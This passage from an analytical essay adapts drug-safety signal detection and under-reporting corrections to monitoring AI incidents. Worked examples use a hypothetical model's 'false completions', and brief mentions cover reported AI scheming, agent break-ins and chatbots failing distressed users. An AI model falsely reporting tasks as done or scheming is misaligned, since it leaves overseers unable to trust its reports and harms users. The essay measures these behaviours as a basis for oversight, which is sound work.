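*Masking* occurs when a large number of reports of an event for one product hides another product's disproportion for the same event. Suppose the database of 20,000 reports that includes M also has 1,000 reports about model N, of which 10 allege a false completion, and 2,000 reports about model P, of which 100 allege one.

| Comparison group | False completions, model N | False completions, comparison group | PRR for N |
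|---|---|---|---|
| All other systems | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 190 of 19,000 (1.0%) | 1.0 |
| All other systems except P | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 90 of 17,000 (0.53%) | 1.9 |

N looks ordinary until the analyst removes P. Even then it narrowly misses the usual thresholds, with a PRR just under 2 and an ROR with a lower confidence limit of 0.98. If one more of N's 1,000 reports described a false completion, N would meet both thresholds.

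Fusaroli and colleagues found a case in which masking delayed a signal by about seven years. Statins are an established cause of severe muscle breakdown and account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of the condition. The antidepressant venlafaxine showed no visible excess until 2010 when the statin reports were included, but excluding them reveals an excess in 2003, with 14 reports against an expected 6.

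Masking is likely in AI databases because a few products attract much of the attention. The analyst can look for any product that supplies a large share of an event's reports and repeat the screen without it. This raises every other product's ratio for that event (M's PRR would go from 3.3 to 6.8), so the analyst will have more signals to investigate, and some will be false alarms. The second screen also excludes P, which is a reason to run both.

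### Who uses the product, and for what

*Confounding* occurs when something other than the product, such as the type of user or task, affects both which product people choose and how likely the event is. Doctors give insulin to people with diabetes, and diabetes raises the risk of a stroke. VigiBase has 167 reports of the most common kind of stroke with insulin, where 114 would be expected. Among reports that give diabetes as the reason for treatment, Fusaroli and colleagues found only 81 such reports, where 166 would be expected.

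For AI agents, the length of the task could have the same effect. The figures below add up exactly to M's original table, but every system performs equally badly on the same kind of task:

| Reports about | False completions, model M | False completions, other systems | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, unsupervised tasks | 22 of 400 (5.5%) | 88 of 1,600 (5.5%) | 1.0 |
| All other uses | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | 88 of 17,600 (0.5%) | 1.0 |
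| Total | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 176 of 19,200 (0.92%) | 3.3 |

Half of M's reports concern long tasks, compared with a twelfth of the reports about other systems, and this difference alone produces the PRR of 3.3. Newly released models may be particularly prone to this problem, because customers are likely to try them on work that older models couldn't do. Doctors similarly tend to prescribe newer drugs to sicker patients.

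Confounding can also hide an excess. Finasteride, a drug taken mostly by men, has 59 reports of breast cancer against an expected 47, which isn't a significant difference. But the expected figure comes from a database that includes many women. Among men alone, there are 47 reports against an expected 1. A model used mainly for short, closely supervised tasks could appear safe for the same reason.

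Other products used at the same time can also confound reports. The blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide has 512 reports of coughing, when 455 would be expected. Doctors often prescribe it with ACE inhibitors, which do cause coughing, and the excess disappears when researchers remove reports that mention ACE inhibitors. An AI model could likewise be blamed for failures caused by a faulty agent framework that its customers happen to prefer.

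The main check is to restrict the comparison to similar uses. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* gives the example of a suspected link between SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, and sudden kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared the drugs with suitable alternatives, and later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may even protect the kidneys.

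This check requires knowing how the model was being used, which many reports don't state. Fusaroli and colleagues trust a stated reason for treatment more than the absence of one. Similarly, someone analyzing AI incidents should compare models among reports that explicitly mention a long task, and not assume that all the other reports involve short ones.

Sometimes the reported event is the reason for using the product. Lanadelumab prevents attacks of hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder that people are born with. It has 1,707 reports of that disorder, against an expected 0.6, because the people who take it already have the disorder. Similarly, a model that companies use to check other agents' work would appear in many reports of false completions. It's hard to tell a reason for use from an effect of the product with statistics alone, but reading a few of the reports will show the difference.

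### Duplicates and organised reports

Duplicates inflate a ratio when they concentrate on one product and event. If each of 8 false completions by M led to three reports, from a user, a journalist and the developer, the total would be 24 and the PRR 3.3. Duplicates that are spread evenly leave the ratio unchanged but make its confidence interval too narrow. If every report in the database appeared twice, M's ROR would still be 3.34, but the correct interval would be 1.81 to 6.16 instead of 2.17 to 5.15.

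Duplicates can make up a large share of reports. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, began with 21.6 million FDA records and removed 3.4 million (16%) as duplicates by keeping only the latest version of each numbered case. That method misses duplicates when two people report the same event under different case numbers, and most AI reports have no shared case number. Looser matching could wrongly remove some of the few genuine reports of a rare failure.

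Lawsuits can generate many reports that are distinct but not independent. The VigiBase database has 886 reports linking the chemotherapy drug docetaxel to anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, against an expected 101. Nearly all of these reports (95%) list the same seven complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress. Only six other reports in the database have that combination. Fusaroli and colleagues think a single court case probably produced the cluster. When they removed all reports with the seven complaints, 67 reports of anhedonia with docetaxel remained, fewer than the expected 97.

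Reports linking the acne drug isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease had a similar problem. *Alleged isotretinoin-associated inflammatory bowel disease* (2013) found that lawyers had filed 1,944 of the 2,214 reports (88%), but only 3.6% of the reports on all drugs. The study calculated that this had inflated the signal by a factor of 5.82. *Isotretinoin Does Not Increase the Risk of Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (Gupta, Ray and colleagues, 2025) compared patient records and found no added risk.

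Reports from lawsuits can mask signals as well as create them. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes a test in which two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, screened the FDA's reports with and without those linked to litigation. Of the 209,198 signals the two screens produced, 90% appeared in both, and about 4% appeared only after the officials removed the litigation reports. Litigation reports made up 65% of all reports for metoclopramide, a stomach drug. A reaction that the lawsuits don't mention would therefore make up about a third as large a share of the drug's reports as it would without them.

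A law firm could collect complaints from people who say a chatbot harmed them, or a campaign could give its supporters a complaint template. Signs of such organized reporting include repeated wording, an unusual combination of allegations and a burst of reports from one sender. *Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* measures concentration as the share of a signal's reports that comes from its most-reported product. An analyst of AI incidents could calculate the same share for the largest source, the most common wording and the busiest week.

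Removing organised reports can discard real cases, because lawyers and campaigners also find victims who would never have reported themselves. In the FDA test, the remaining 6% or so of signals appeared only when the litigation reports were included, and some of those signals may have been real. Reading a sample of the reports is safer than discarding them all because of who sent them.

### What the checks cost

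Most of these checks discard data, which can hide a weak signal. Suppose a model really does have twice the expected number of false completions, with 16 reports where 8 were expected. The lower limit of its IC is 0.11, which is above zero, so this counts as a signal. If the analyst keeps only the reports from before a news story and half remain, the model has 8 reports where 4 were expected. The ratio is the same, but the lower limit falls to −0.30 and the signal disappears. Restricting the analysis to one type of task or one country can have the same effect.

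A restricted comparison group can hide a real problem. The leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel has 70 reports of anaemia against an expected 23. When the comparison is limited to leukaemia patients, who are prone to anaemia anyway, it has 33 against an expected 36. But three other drugs associated with anaemia make up about a third of that narrower group, so Fusaroli and colleagues don't take the second result as proof that the first was false. An analyst who compares an AI agent only with other agents should check whether one or two agents with the same flaw dominate the group.

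Selecting reports by severity is particularly risky because it can hide a disproportion. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and it has 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152. Among reports classed as serious, it has 261 against an expected 291. People who take it are already very ill, so even reports of their milder reactions often count as serious. For other drugs, keeping only serious reports removes many mild ones, so heart failure makes up a larger share of the rest, which raises the expected count. An AI model that runs critical business systems could look safer for the same reason if an analyst kept only high-severity incidents, because almost anything that goes wrong in those systems is severe.

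Each additional check is another chance to find a spurious signal or lose a real one, so it is better to choose two or three in advance, based on the biases most likely to affect the pair in question. For M, the checks would be a monthly ratio around the date of the article and a comparison among long tasks. If their results differ from the original screen's, the signal is uncertain and someone should read the reports.

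Even a signal that fails every check may be real. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight, fewer than the expected 37. The World Health Organization's monitoring centre still identified a signal in 2009 from 16 detailed cases in eight countries. In four of those cases the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of the four it returned when the patient resumed it.

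### Overstated results and the READUS-PV checklist

Many published analyses skip these checks and draw strong conclusions anyway. *Exploring the complexities* cites a review of 100 disproportionality studies, of which 78% lacked clear definitions of the cases, the reactions or the comparison group, and 32% omitted the threshold for a signal. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 66% of published analyses over-interpret their findings.

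In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on READUS-PV, a checklist published in 2024. It has 14 items for the full article and four for the abstract. The items cover what researchers should disclose but don't prescribe how to do the analysis. Studies from 2026, including those on weight-loss drugs and facial skincare, follow it.

Most of the checklist would suit AI with little change. An analyst of AI incidents should disclose:

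- the database, the case definition and the comparison group, with reasons for each choice
- how the analyst cleaned the data, with a diagram of how many reports remained at each stage
- which bias each additional check addresses
- all the results, including those that found nothing
- whether anyone read the individual reports, and how
- the data and code, where possible, and the registration number of any advance plan.

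READUS-PV asks for a registration number only if there is one. For AI, registering the plan in advance should be standard, since the choice of comparison group alone can reverse a result. The analyst should also state which model versions the reports cover and include a dated list of releases and major news stories, neither of which the drug checklist needs.

*Exploring the complexities* points out that nobody has yet established that the checklist reduces false alarms. An analyst can document a biased comparison perfectly and still get the wrong answer. The article, whose authors all work for the drug company Takeda, also calls for limits on which signals researchers make public before someone has validated them. Such limits are easier to defend for drugs, where a regulator sees the reports and can investigate. Where no regulator does this for AI, the same limits could leave the developer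 in control of a signal that calls its own claim into question.

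## Correcting for unreported events and growth in use

A disproportion in reports does not show how often an event occurs, so testing a claim such as "at most 1 event per 100,000 conversations" also requires estimates of how many events went unreported and how much people used the model. Drug researchers have measured under-reporting for decades, and their results mostly give reasons not to apply a standard correction.

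### How many drug reactions go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers search a group of patients intensively for drug reactions, then check how many of those reactions reached the official reporting system. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

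If a share *u* of events goes unreported, each report stands for 1/(1 − *u*) events:

| Share unreported | Multiplier | Events implied by 10 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 5.6 | 56 |
| 94% | 16.7 | 167 |
| 98% | 50 | 500 |

The multiplier is therefore about 17, with a range of roughly 6 to 50. About half of the studies fall outside that range. At the high end, small changes in the share of unreported events have a large effect on the multiplier. If 99% of events go unreported instead of 98%, it doubles from 50 to 100.

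Serious drug reactions aren't reliably reported more often than others. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for serious reactions.

Individual studies vary far more. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4% of the cases reached the national programme, which would give a multiplier of 25. At one Australian hospital, staff filed reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, which would give a multiplier of 1.4. In *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*, only 2 of 146 reactions led to a formal report, a multiplier of 73.

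The most extreme figures concern eye drops. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared reports sent to a manufacturer with reactions that patients described in follow-up phone calls. The manufacturer received 75 reports about a glaucoma treatment, from about 195 million daily doses sold. In the calls, 246 patients who had used about 15,000 doses described 94 reactions. These rates imply about 17,000 reactions for every report, and the same calculation for artificial tears gives 28,000.

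These two multipliers are uncertain. Patients may not have used every dose sold, and people who get three calls about side effects will mention even a brief sting. The patients who were phoned also lived in Peru, which isn't among the 13 countries that supplied the reports on the glaucoma drug. But the study still illustrates how much reporting rates can differ between reactions, even for one product. Eye irritation accounted for 76 of the 94 reactions in the phone calls and only 19 of the 75 reports. The multiplier is about 53,000 for eye irritation and 4,300 for all other reactions.

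### Why no drug multiplier carries over to AI

Across these drug studies, multipliers range from 1.4 to about 53,000, because the chance of a report depends on the product, the reaction, who notices it and which database receives it. There is no reason to expect the chance of a report to be more uniform for AI failures. Doctors can report a drug reaction directly to a regulator, but an AI event usually has to interest a journalist before it enters a public database. A multiplier also inflates false reports along with true ones, and when there are no reports it gives an estimate of zero, even if events occurred.

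A developer can instead measure the reporting probability for its own product. Suppose it audits 100,000 random conversations and finds 20 false completions. At that rate, a month with 50 million conversations would contain about 10,000. If users reported 200 of them, the reporting probability is 2% and the multiplier is 50. With only 20 events in the audit, sampling error alone means the probability could be between about 1.3% and 3.3%. If the developer published the figure, outsiders could use it to interpret new reports between audits. The figure would apply only to false completions, and the developer would have to measure it again after a burst of publicity.

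### Why people don't report

Reviews of why people stay silent about drug reactions often use a list of motives that the British doctor William Inman drew up in 1976 and called the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies and sorted the reasons they found into an expanded version of the list:

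| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time or interest, or putting it off | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe and their serious reactions already known | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Doubt that anyone can tell whether the drug was the cause | 34% | 34% |
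| No reporting form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

The reasons had hardly changed since the team's previous review in 2009. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades, so a reporting probability measured just after training will soon be too high.

Patients are a closer parallel to people who use AI. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found only 13 relevant studies. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting, appearing in ten studies, and the share of patients who gave it ranged from 11% to 73%. Others thought that reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point once the reaction had passed. In three studies, better-educated people were more likely to report. These findings probably understate the problem, since people who ignore reporting forms may well ignore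 surveys too, and none of the 13 studies described the people who didn't respond.

Most of these reasons also apply to AI incidents. A user whose chatbot invents a reference may not know that anyone collects such reports, or may just ask again. A programmer whose agent deleted a database may wonder whether their own instructions caused it, and may not want their employer to find out.

Familiarity can also reduce reporting. In one survey cited by Aung and colleagues, 76% of doctors said one reason they didn't report a reaction was that it was already well known. If AI users behave the same way, reports of a common failure will decline as people get used to it, even if it happens just as often.

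### Where AI events drop out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six stages that an event must pass through to enter a public database. The examples below are invented:

| Stage | What has to happen | How an event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | An agent changes one figure in a long spreadsheet |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | A manager blames a clerk |
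| Recording | A record exists and survives | The service deletes old conversations |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone willing to report it | The company settles the complaint privately |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor treats it as an ordinary software fault |

Losses compound across the six stages. If 70% of the remaining events pass each stage, only about 12% reach the database, and if half pass each stage, fewer than 2% do.

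The harms most often missing from incident databases are slow, spread thinly over many people and hard to attribute, especially when they affect poor or remote communities. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that spreads on social media will almost certainly be recorded. Cases of algorithmic bias that reach court fall in between. A database can therefore contain more chatbot scandals than credit-scoring failures even if the credit-scoring failures hurt far more people.

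Fraud is one of the few areas with a measured reporting rate. The framework cites American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. It applies this rate to a kind of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying the FBI's complaints by about 20 gives 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. These totals are very rough because the surveys are old and cover mass-market fraud in general, and nobody knows how many of the scams used AI. If the reporting rate stayed the same, the percentage growth between the two years doesn't depend on the multiplier. Trends are therefore often more reliable than totals, though publicity or a new reporting channel can still distort them.

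Some events are missing from the data only because they are reported late. For self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, the average delay between event and report was 170 days, so counts for recent months are too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* corrects for this with *nowcasting*, which divides a recent count by the share of incidents normally reported by that point. If 40% are normally reported within a month, 4 reported incidents from last month imply 10 in total. However, the delays are measured only from incidents that have already been reported, so the correction will be too small if some events take years to be reported.

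### Testing a news-based database against mandatory records

Self-driving cars are one of the few areas where a news-based incident database can be checked against fuller records. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles driven. In April 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which has 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

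The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

Small numbers explain part of this. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. If collisions averaged nine a month with a standard deviation of five, and the database picked up one in 15 at random, the expected correlation would still be only about 0.4. The two sources also don't cover quite the same events, because the database includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human supervises.

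The researchers then sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated", according to how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, so there was almost no agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.062). But 46 of the months could not have matched, because the database had no incidents in them. Those months automatically went into the phase "no evidenced occurrence", which never applied to the state's records.

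The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but the dates it lists, January 2019 to February 2025, cover 74 months. The published percentages fit 85 months (13 matches out of 85 is 15.3%), so the error is probably in the dates.

#### Missed turning points

A method for finding abrupt shifts in a series detected five in the collision records and three in the database. Two coincided, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three shifts in the collision records, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, did not appear in the database. The researchers link the April 2020 shift to the pandemic and the August 2023 shift to Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Cruise link is weak, because the suspension came in October 2023, two months after the shift.

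After Cruise's suspension, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Over the following six months, the average number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, though the rise was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute it to press coverage. Anyone relying on the database would have had no sign that a major source of collisions had disappeared.

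#### The trend per mile

State mileage figures were available for December 2020 to November 2024. Over those four years, the database recorded 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count of incidents was roughly flat, while that rate fell by 0.023 a month.

The researchers suggest that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. They may be right, but the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least this steep more than a quarter of the time. Thirty-nine incidents are too few to distinguish a large improvement from no change.

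#### Would experts do better?

To correct for this, the paper proposes a panel of experts who combine incident reports with their knowledge of the industry. To illustrate the approach, the researchers set aside Tesla incidents, focused on California and read the remaining reports. They identified three important moments: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the database in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023.

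Experts could avoid some mistakes, such as reading a burst of articles about Cruise as a burst of collisions. But the researchers did this exercise themselves, in a paper that also analyses the collision records, so it doesn't test whether an independent panel would reach the same answers. A proper test would have several experts commit to their judgements before seeing the mandatory records. The researchers also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a release claim, because it assumes what they are trying to check. The researchers acknowledge that their method identified changes in deployment and not in underlying risk.

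#### Deepfakes

No official records exist for deepfakes, so the researchers estimated exposure by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity. After these adjustments, the level of incidents, based on the 296 in the database, jumped in March 2022 and stayed above the earlier level for the remaining 43 months. The paper calls this an irreversible change.

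The jump remains when several of the settings are changed, but that doesn't show that the exposure measure is valid. A star only shows that someone bookmarked a tool, and one person can use a tool to make thousands of fakes or none. The analysis also leaves out commercial apps. The paper attributes the jump to two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, that came out in 2023.

The paper's finer analysis, which allows five periods instead of three, also undermines the conclusion. In that analysis, the level from October 2021 to December 2022 was the same as in the first three years. It rose in January 2023 and fell almost all the way back in February 2025. The policy label for deepfakes since 2022 also changes from "unmitigated" in the paper's simplified scheme to "mitigated" in its full scheme.

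### Estimating missing events from two lists

If mandatory records don't exist, an analyst may be able to estimate the number of missing events from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose one database contains 120 incidents of a certain kind, another contains 90, and 30 appear in both. The second database caught 30 of the first one's 120, or 25%. If it also caught 25% of all incidents, its 90 must come from a total of 360:

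total = (120 × 90) / 30 = 360

The two databases together contain 180 distinct incidents, and an estimated 180 more are missing from both, for a total of about 360. Because the size of the overlap depends partly on chance, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 270 to 440.

The calculation assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. News-based databases break this assumption. *A pragmatic classification framework* notes that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Suppose there were really 1,000 incidents, but only 200 received press coverage. One database picks up 60% of those 200 and the other independently picks up 45%, which again gives 120 and 90. The expected overlap is now 54 (60% of 45% of 200), and the estimate is

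(120 × 90) / 54 = 200

The method correctly estimated the number of incidents in the news but missed the 800 that were not. The large overlap between the databases makes them look nearly complete, even though they omit the same incidents.

Matching errors, by contrast, usually make the estimate too high. If an analyst fails to recognise 10 of the 30 shared incidents because the two databases describe them differently, the estimate rises from 360 to 540. The estimate is also too high when incidents in one database are less likely to appear in the other. For example, a user who gets a refund after complaining to the developer may not post about the incident.

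The best lists to compare are those whose events were found in different ways, such as through a developer's log search and through its customers' complaints. A third list helps to show whether any two overlap more than chance would explain. Adding more lists cannot correct for events that had no chance of appearing in any of them.

### Separating harm from growth in use

Even a perfect count of events would mislead if use had grown in the meantime. *A pragmatic classification framework* deals with this by estimating harm (*H*) and exposure (*E*) separately for two periods, in answer to a "monitoring question" written with its SORT template. The change in harm per unit of exposure is

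(H₂ / H₁) / (E₂ / E₁)

A result below 1 means that each use has become less harmful. If exposure is growing at the same time, the trend is "mitigating" in the framework's terms, even though total harm may still be rising. If exposure and harm per use are both growing, the trend is "escalating".

Direct measurements are the best evidence. Without them, the analyst combines indirect figures, then consults experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

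Self-driving cars are again the easiest case. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the framework estimates that miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 crashes per million miles. The 2025 mileage is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from Waymo's announcements and averaged two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of these shares would put the 2025 rate at about 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. These records cover more than 1,500 crashes, so they give much stronger evidence of a decline than the 39 news stories.

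#### Chatbots and self-harm

The framework's main example asks how often chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. The incident databases were little help, with a handful of individual cases and a few composite stories that swamped the count. The researchers instead built an estimate from published figures:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, and assumed that 18% were American.
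2. They scaled this up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%.
3. They applied OpenAI's figure that around 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
4. They multiplied by the share of bad replies, based on OpenAI's tests of successive models: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

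| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | about 0.55 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 55% of its earlier level, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous.

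#### Testing the assumptions

Several of the weakest inputs don't affect the 0.55 ratio. If the true share of users in distress were 0.05% or 0.5% instead of 0.15%, harm and exposure would change by the same factor, so the ratio would stay the same. The result depends almost entirely on the bad-reply rates in step 4.

Those rates come from OpenAI's tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The tests also didn't cover models older than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the 60% for the start of that year is a guess. Some users may have kept choosing older models after safer ones became the default, which would make the fall in late 2025 too steep.

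The boldest assumption is that every other chatbot had the same bad-reply rates as ChatGPT and improved at the same time. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini as of May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI are designed to agree with users and are popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the best-known suicide cases.

To see how much this matters, suppose that ChatGPT accounted for 8 million of the 12 million conversations in 2025:

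| Assumption | Harm per conversation in 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|
| All chatbots improved like ChatGPT | 0.55 |
| Other chatbots did not improve at all | 0.70 |
| Every such conversation on other chatbots went wrong in 2025 | 0.93 |
| All improved, but the 2024 rate was 40% instead of 60% | 0.83 |
| All improved, but the 2024 rate was 30% | 1.11 |

The direction of the trend holds up well even if the other chatbots are worse, because ChatGPT is so large and its test results improved so much. It is more sensitive to the starting figure. If fewer than a third of replies in 2024 were bad, harm per conversation rose. Distressed users may also be more common on companion apps than on ChatGPT, in which case the estimate gives those apps too little weight.

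Annual totals also don't show when the bad-reply rate changed. Under the framework's assumptions, the rate was flat for 19 months and then dropped in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. About four-fifths of that year's harmful conversations would have taken place before the drop. "Mitigating" is a poor description of the first seven months of 2025, when use was growing and the bad-reply rate wasn't falling.

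To reflect their uncertainty, the researchers let each harm figure vary by a factor of 2 and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, both chosen by judgement. Random draws within those ranges give a 58.6% probability of "mitigating" and a 9.8% probability of "escalating", with the rest unclassifiable. The 95% interval for the change in harm per conversation is wide, from about 0.18 to 1.7.

But the draws treat harm and exposure as independent, even though the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in user numbers would affect both and cancel out, while an error in OpenAI's bad-reply rates would not cancel out. So the 58.6% is better read as a sign of moderate confidence than as a measured probability.

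#### When exposure is unknown

The framework gave no classification in three of its five worked examples: AI-assisted cyberattacks on financial companies, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. Attacks are especially difficult to classify because nobody records the failed ones. For deepfake scams, the number of American adults online is easy to find, at about 249 million, but it has barely changed since 2023, so dividing victims by it would make any increase in victims look like a rise in risk per person. But if scam attempts grew faster than victims, each attempt would have become less likely to succeed.

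Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a rise in reports of AI scheming on X. A rough tripling in the use of AI agents could explain it, but they had no usage data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies' spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. Fourfold growth in a year is about 1.6-fold growth over the four months between the first and last months of the X study, well short of a tripling. However, the number of tasks can grow much faster than spending if prices fall, and many of the people posting on X were probably not corporate customers. Monthly task counts from the developers would be a far better measure of exposure.

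## Investigating a signal before acting on it

Suppose that model M's excess of false completions survives the checks for publicity and task length, and that growth in use doesn't explain it either. The developer still doesn't know whether M has a fault, what causes it or how to fix it. Drug regulators handle signals at this stage in a set order. EMA's *GVP Module IX* lists detection, validation, prioritisation, assessment and a recommendation for action, and each step has a rough equivalent for AI:

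| Step | For a drug | For an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Screen reports for disproportion | Screen incident reports, complaints and flags in logs |
| Validation | Check that the reaction is new, and read the case reports | Compare the behaviour with the system card, and read the transcripts |
| Prioritisation | Start with the most serious risks | Start with failures that are severe, hard to reverse or quick to spread |
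| Assessment | Weigh all the evidence that the drug caused the reaction | Replay the task, search logs and try other models |
| Action | Change the label, warn doctors or withdraw the drug | Revise the release claim, add a safeguard, or retrain or withdraw the model |

### Validation and prioritisation

Cutroneo and colleagues divide validation into two checks, one of which is whether a suspected drug reaction is new. This usually means looking for it in the drug's official product information, which can mislead because it may list the reaction under a broader term or differ between countries. The nearest equivalent for AI is the system card. A behaviour that the card already mentions can still be a signal if it turns out to be more severe than the card describes. For example, Anthropic had described milder forms of the faults behind its models' four break-ins before it knew of the break-ins.

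Reviewers also check whether the individual reports support the statistics. They read the written accounts for the patient's history, the timing and the tests that doctors ran. The FDA's public files leave these accounts out, so outside researchers may have to request them under freedom of information laws. AI transcripts are harder for outsiders to get, since those laws generally don't cover private companies.

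Checking only one product's reports can bias the result. Suppose a quarter of the reports of false completions are wrong, both for M and for other systems. If the analyst removes the 6 wrong reports from M's 24 but leaves the 176 about other systems unchecked, M's PRR falls from 3.3 to 2.5, even though M's reports were as accurate as the others. The analyst should check at least a sample of the other reports too.

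A signal can also be tested by looking for it in a second database. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on a set of drug studies, calls replication elsewhere one of the clearest ways to tell a drug's effects from reporting artefacts. Nine of the studies used spontaneous reports, but only one of the nine tried replication. For AI, a developer's complaints file would be a better second source than another database built from the same news stories as the first.

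Evidence about an AI incident can disappear before anyone investigates it, because services delete old conversations and developers retire models. A developer should therefore preserve the logs and the exact model version before ranking a signal. Since every copy of a model has the same flaw, it may also be sensible to block a dangerous behaviour before anyone knows the cause.

### What became of the FDA's signals

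*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar and colleagues, 2022) tracked the 603 potential drug safety signals that the FDA published from its reporting system between 2008 and 2019. According to Physician's Weekly (2022), the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them (about 413) by December 2021, and 78.0% of those (about 322) led to regulatory action. That is more than half of all 603 signals, even if none of the unresolved ones later led to action.

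An analyst of AI incidents shouldn't expect such a high yield from a statistical screen, because the FDA had already judged these signals worth publishing. A screen also produces many signals that nobody would pursue after a first look.

A regulator's decision to act on a safety signal doesn't confirm that the signal was real. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reports that published studies supported only about a third of the FDA's actions on signals. Public assessments from Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in health records and insurance claims, corroborated none of them. The literature review behind these figures covered only signals from 2014 and 2015. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that either the FDA acts on evidence it doesn't publish or signals need fuller evaluation.

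The two-thirds of actions that lacked support were not necessarily mistakes. In many cases nobody may have done a suitable study, and a regulator can reasonably add a warning to a label on modest evidence. AI developers can patch a model even more easily, so a patch that follows a complaint is weak evidence that the complaint was right.

### Two investigations from 2026

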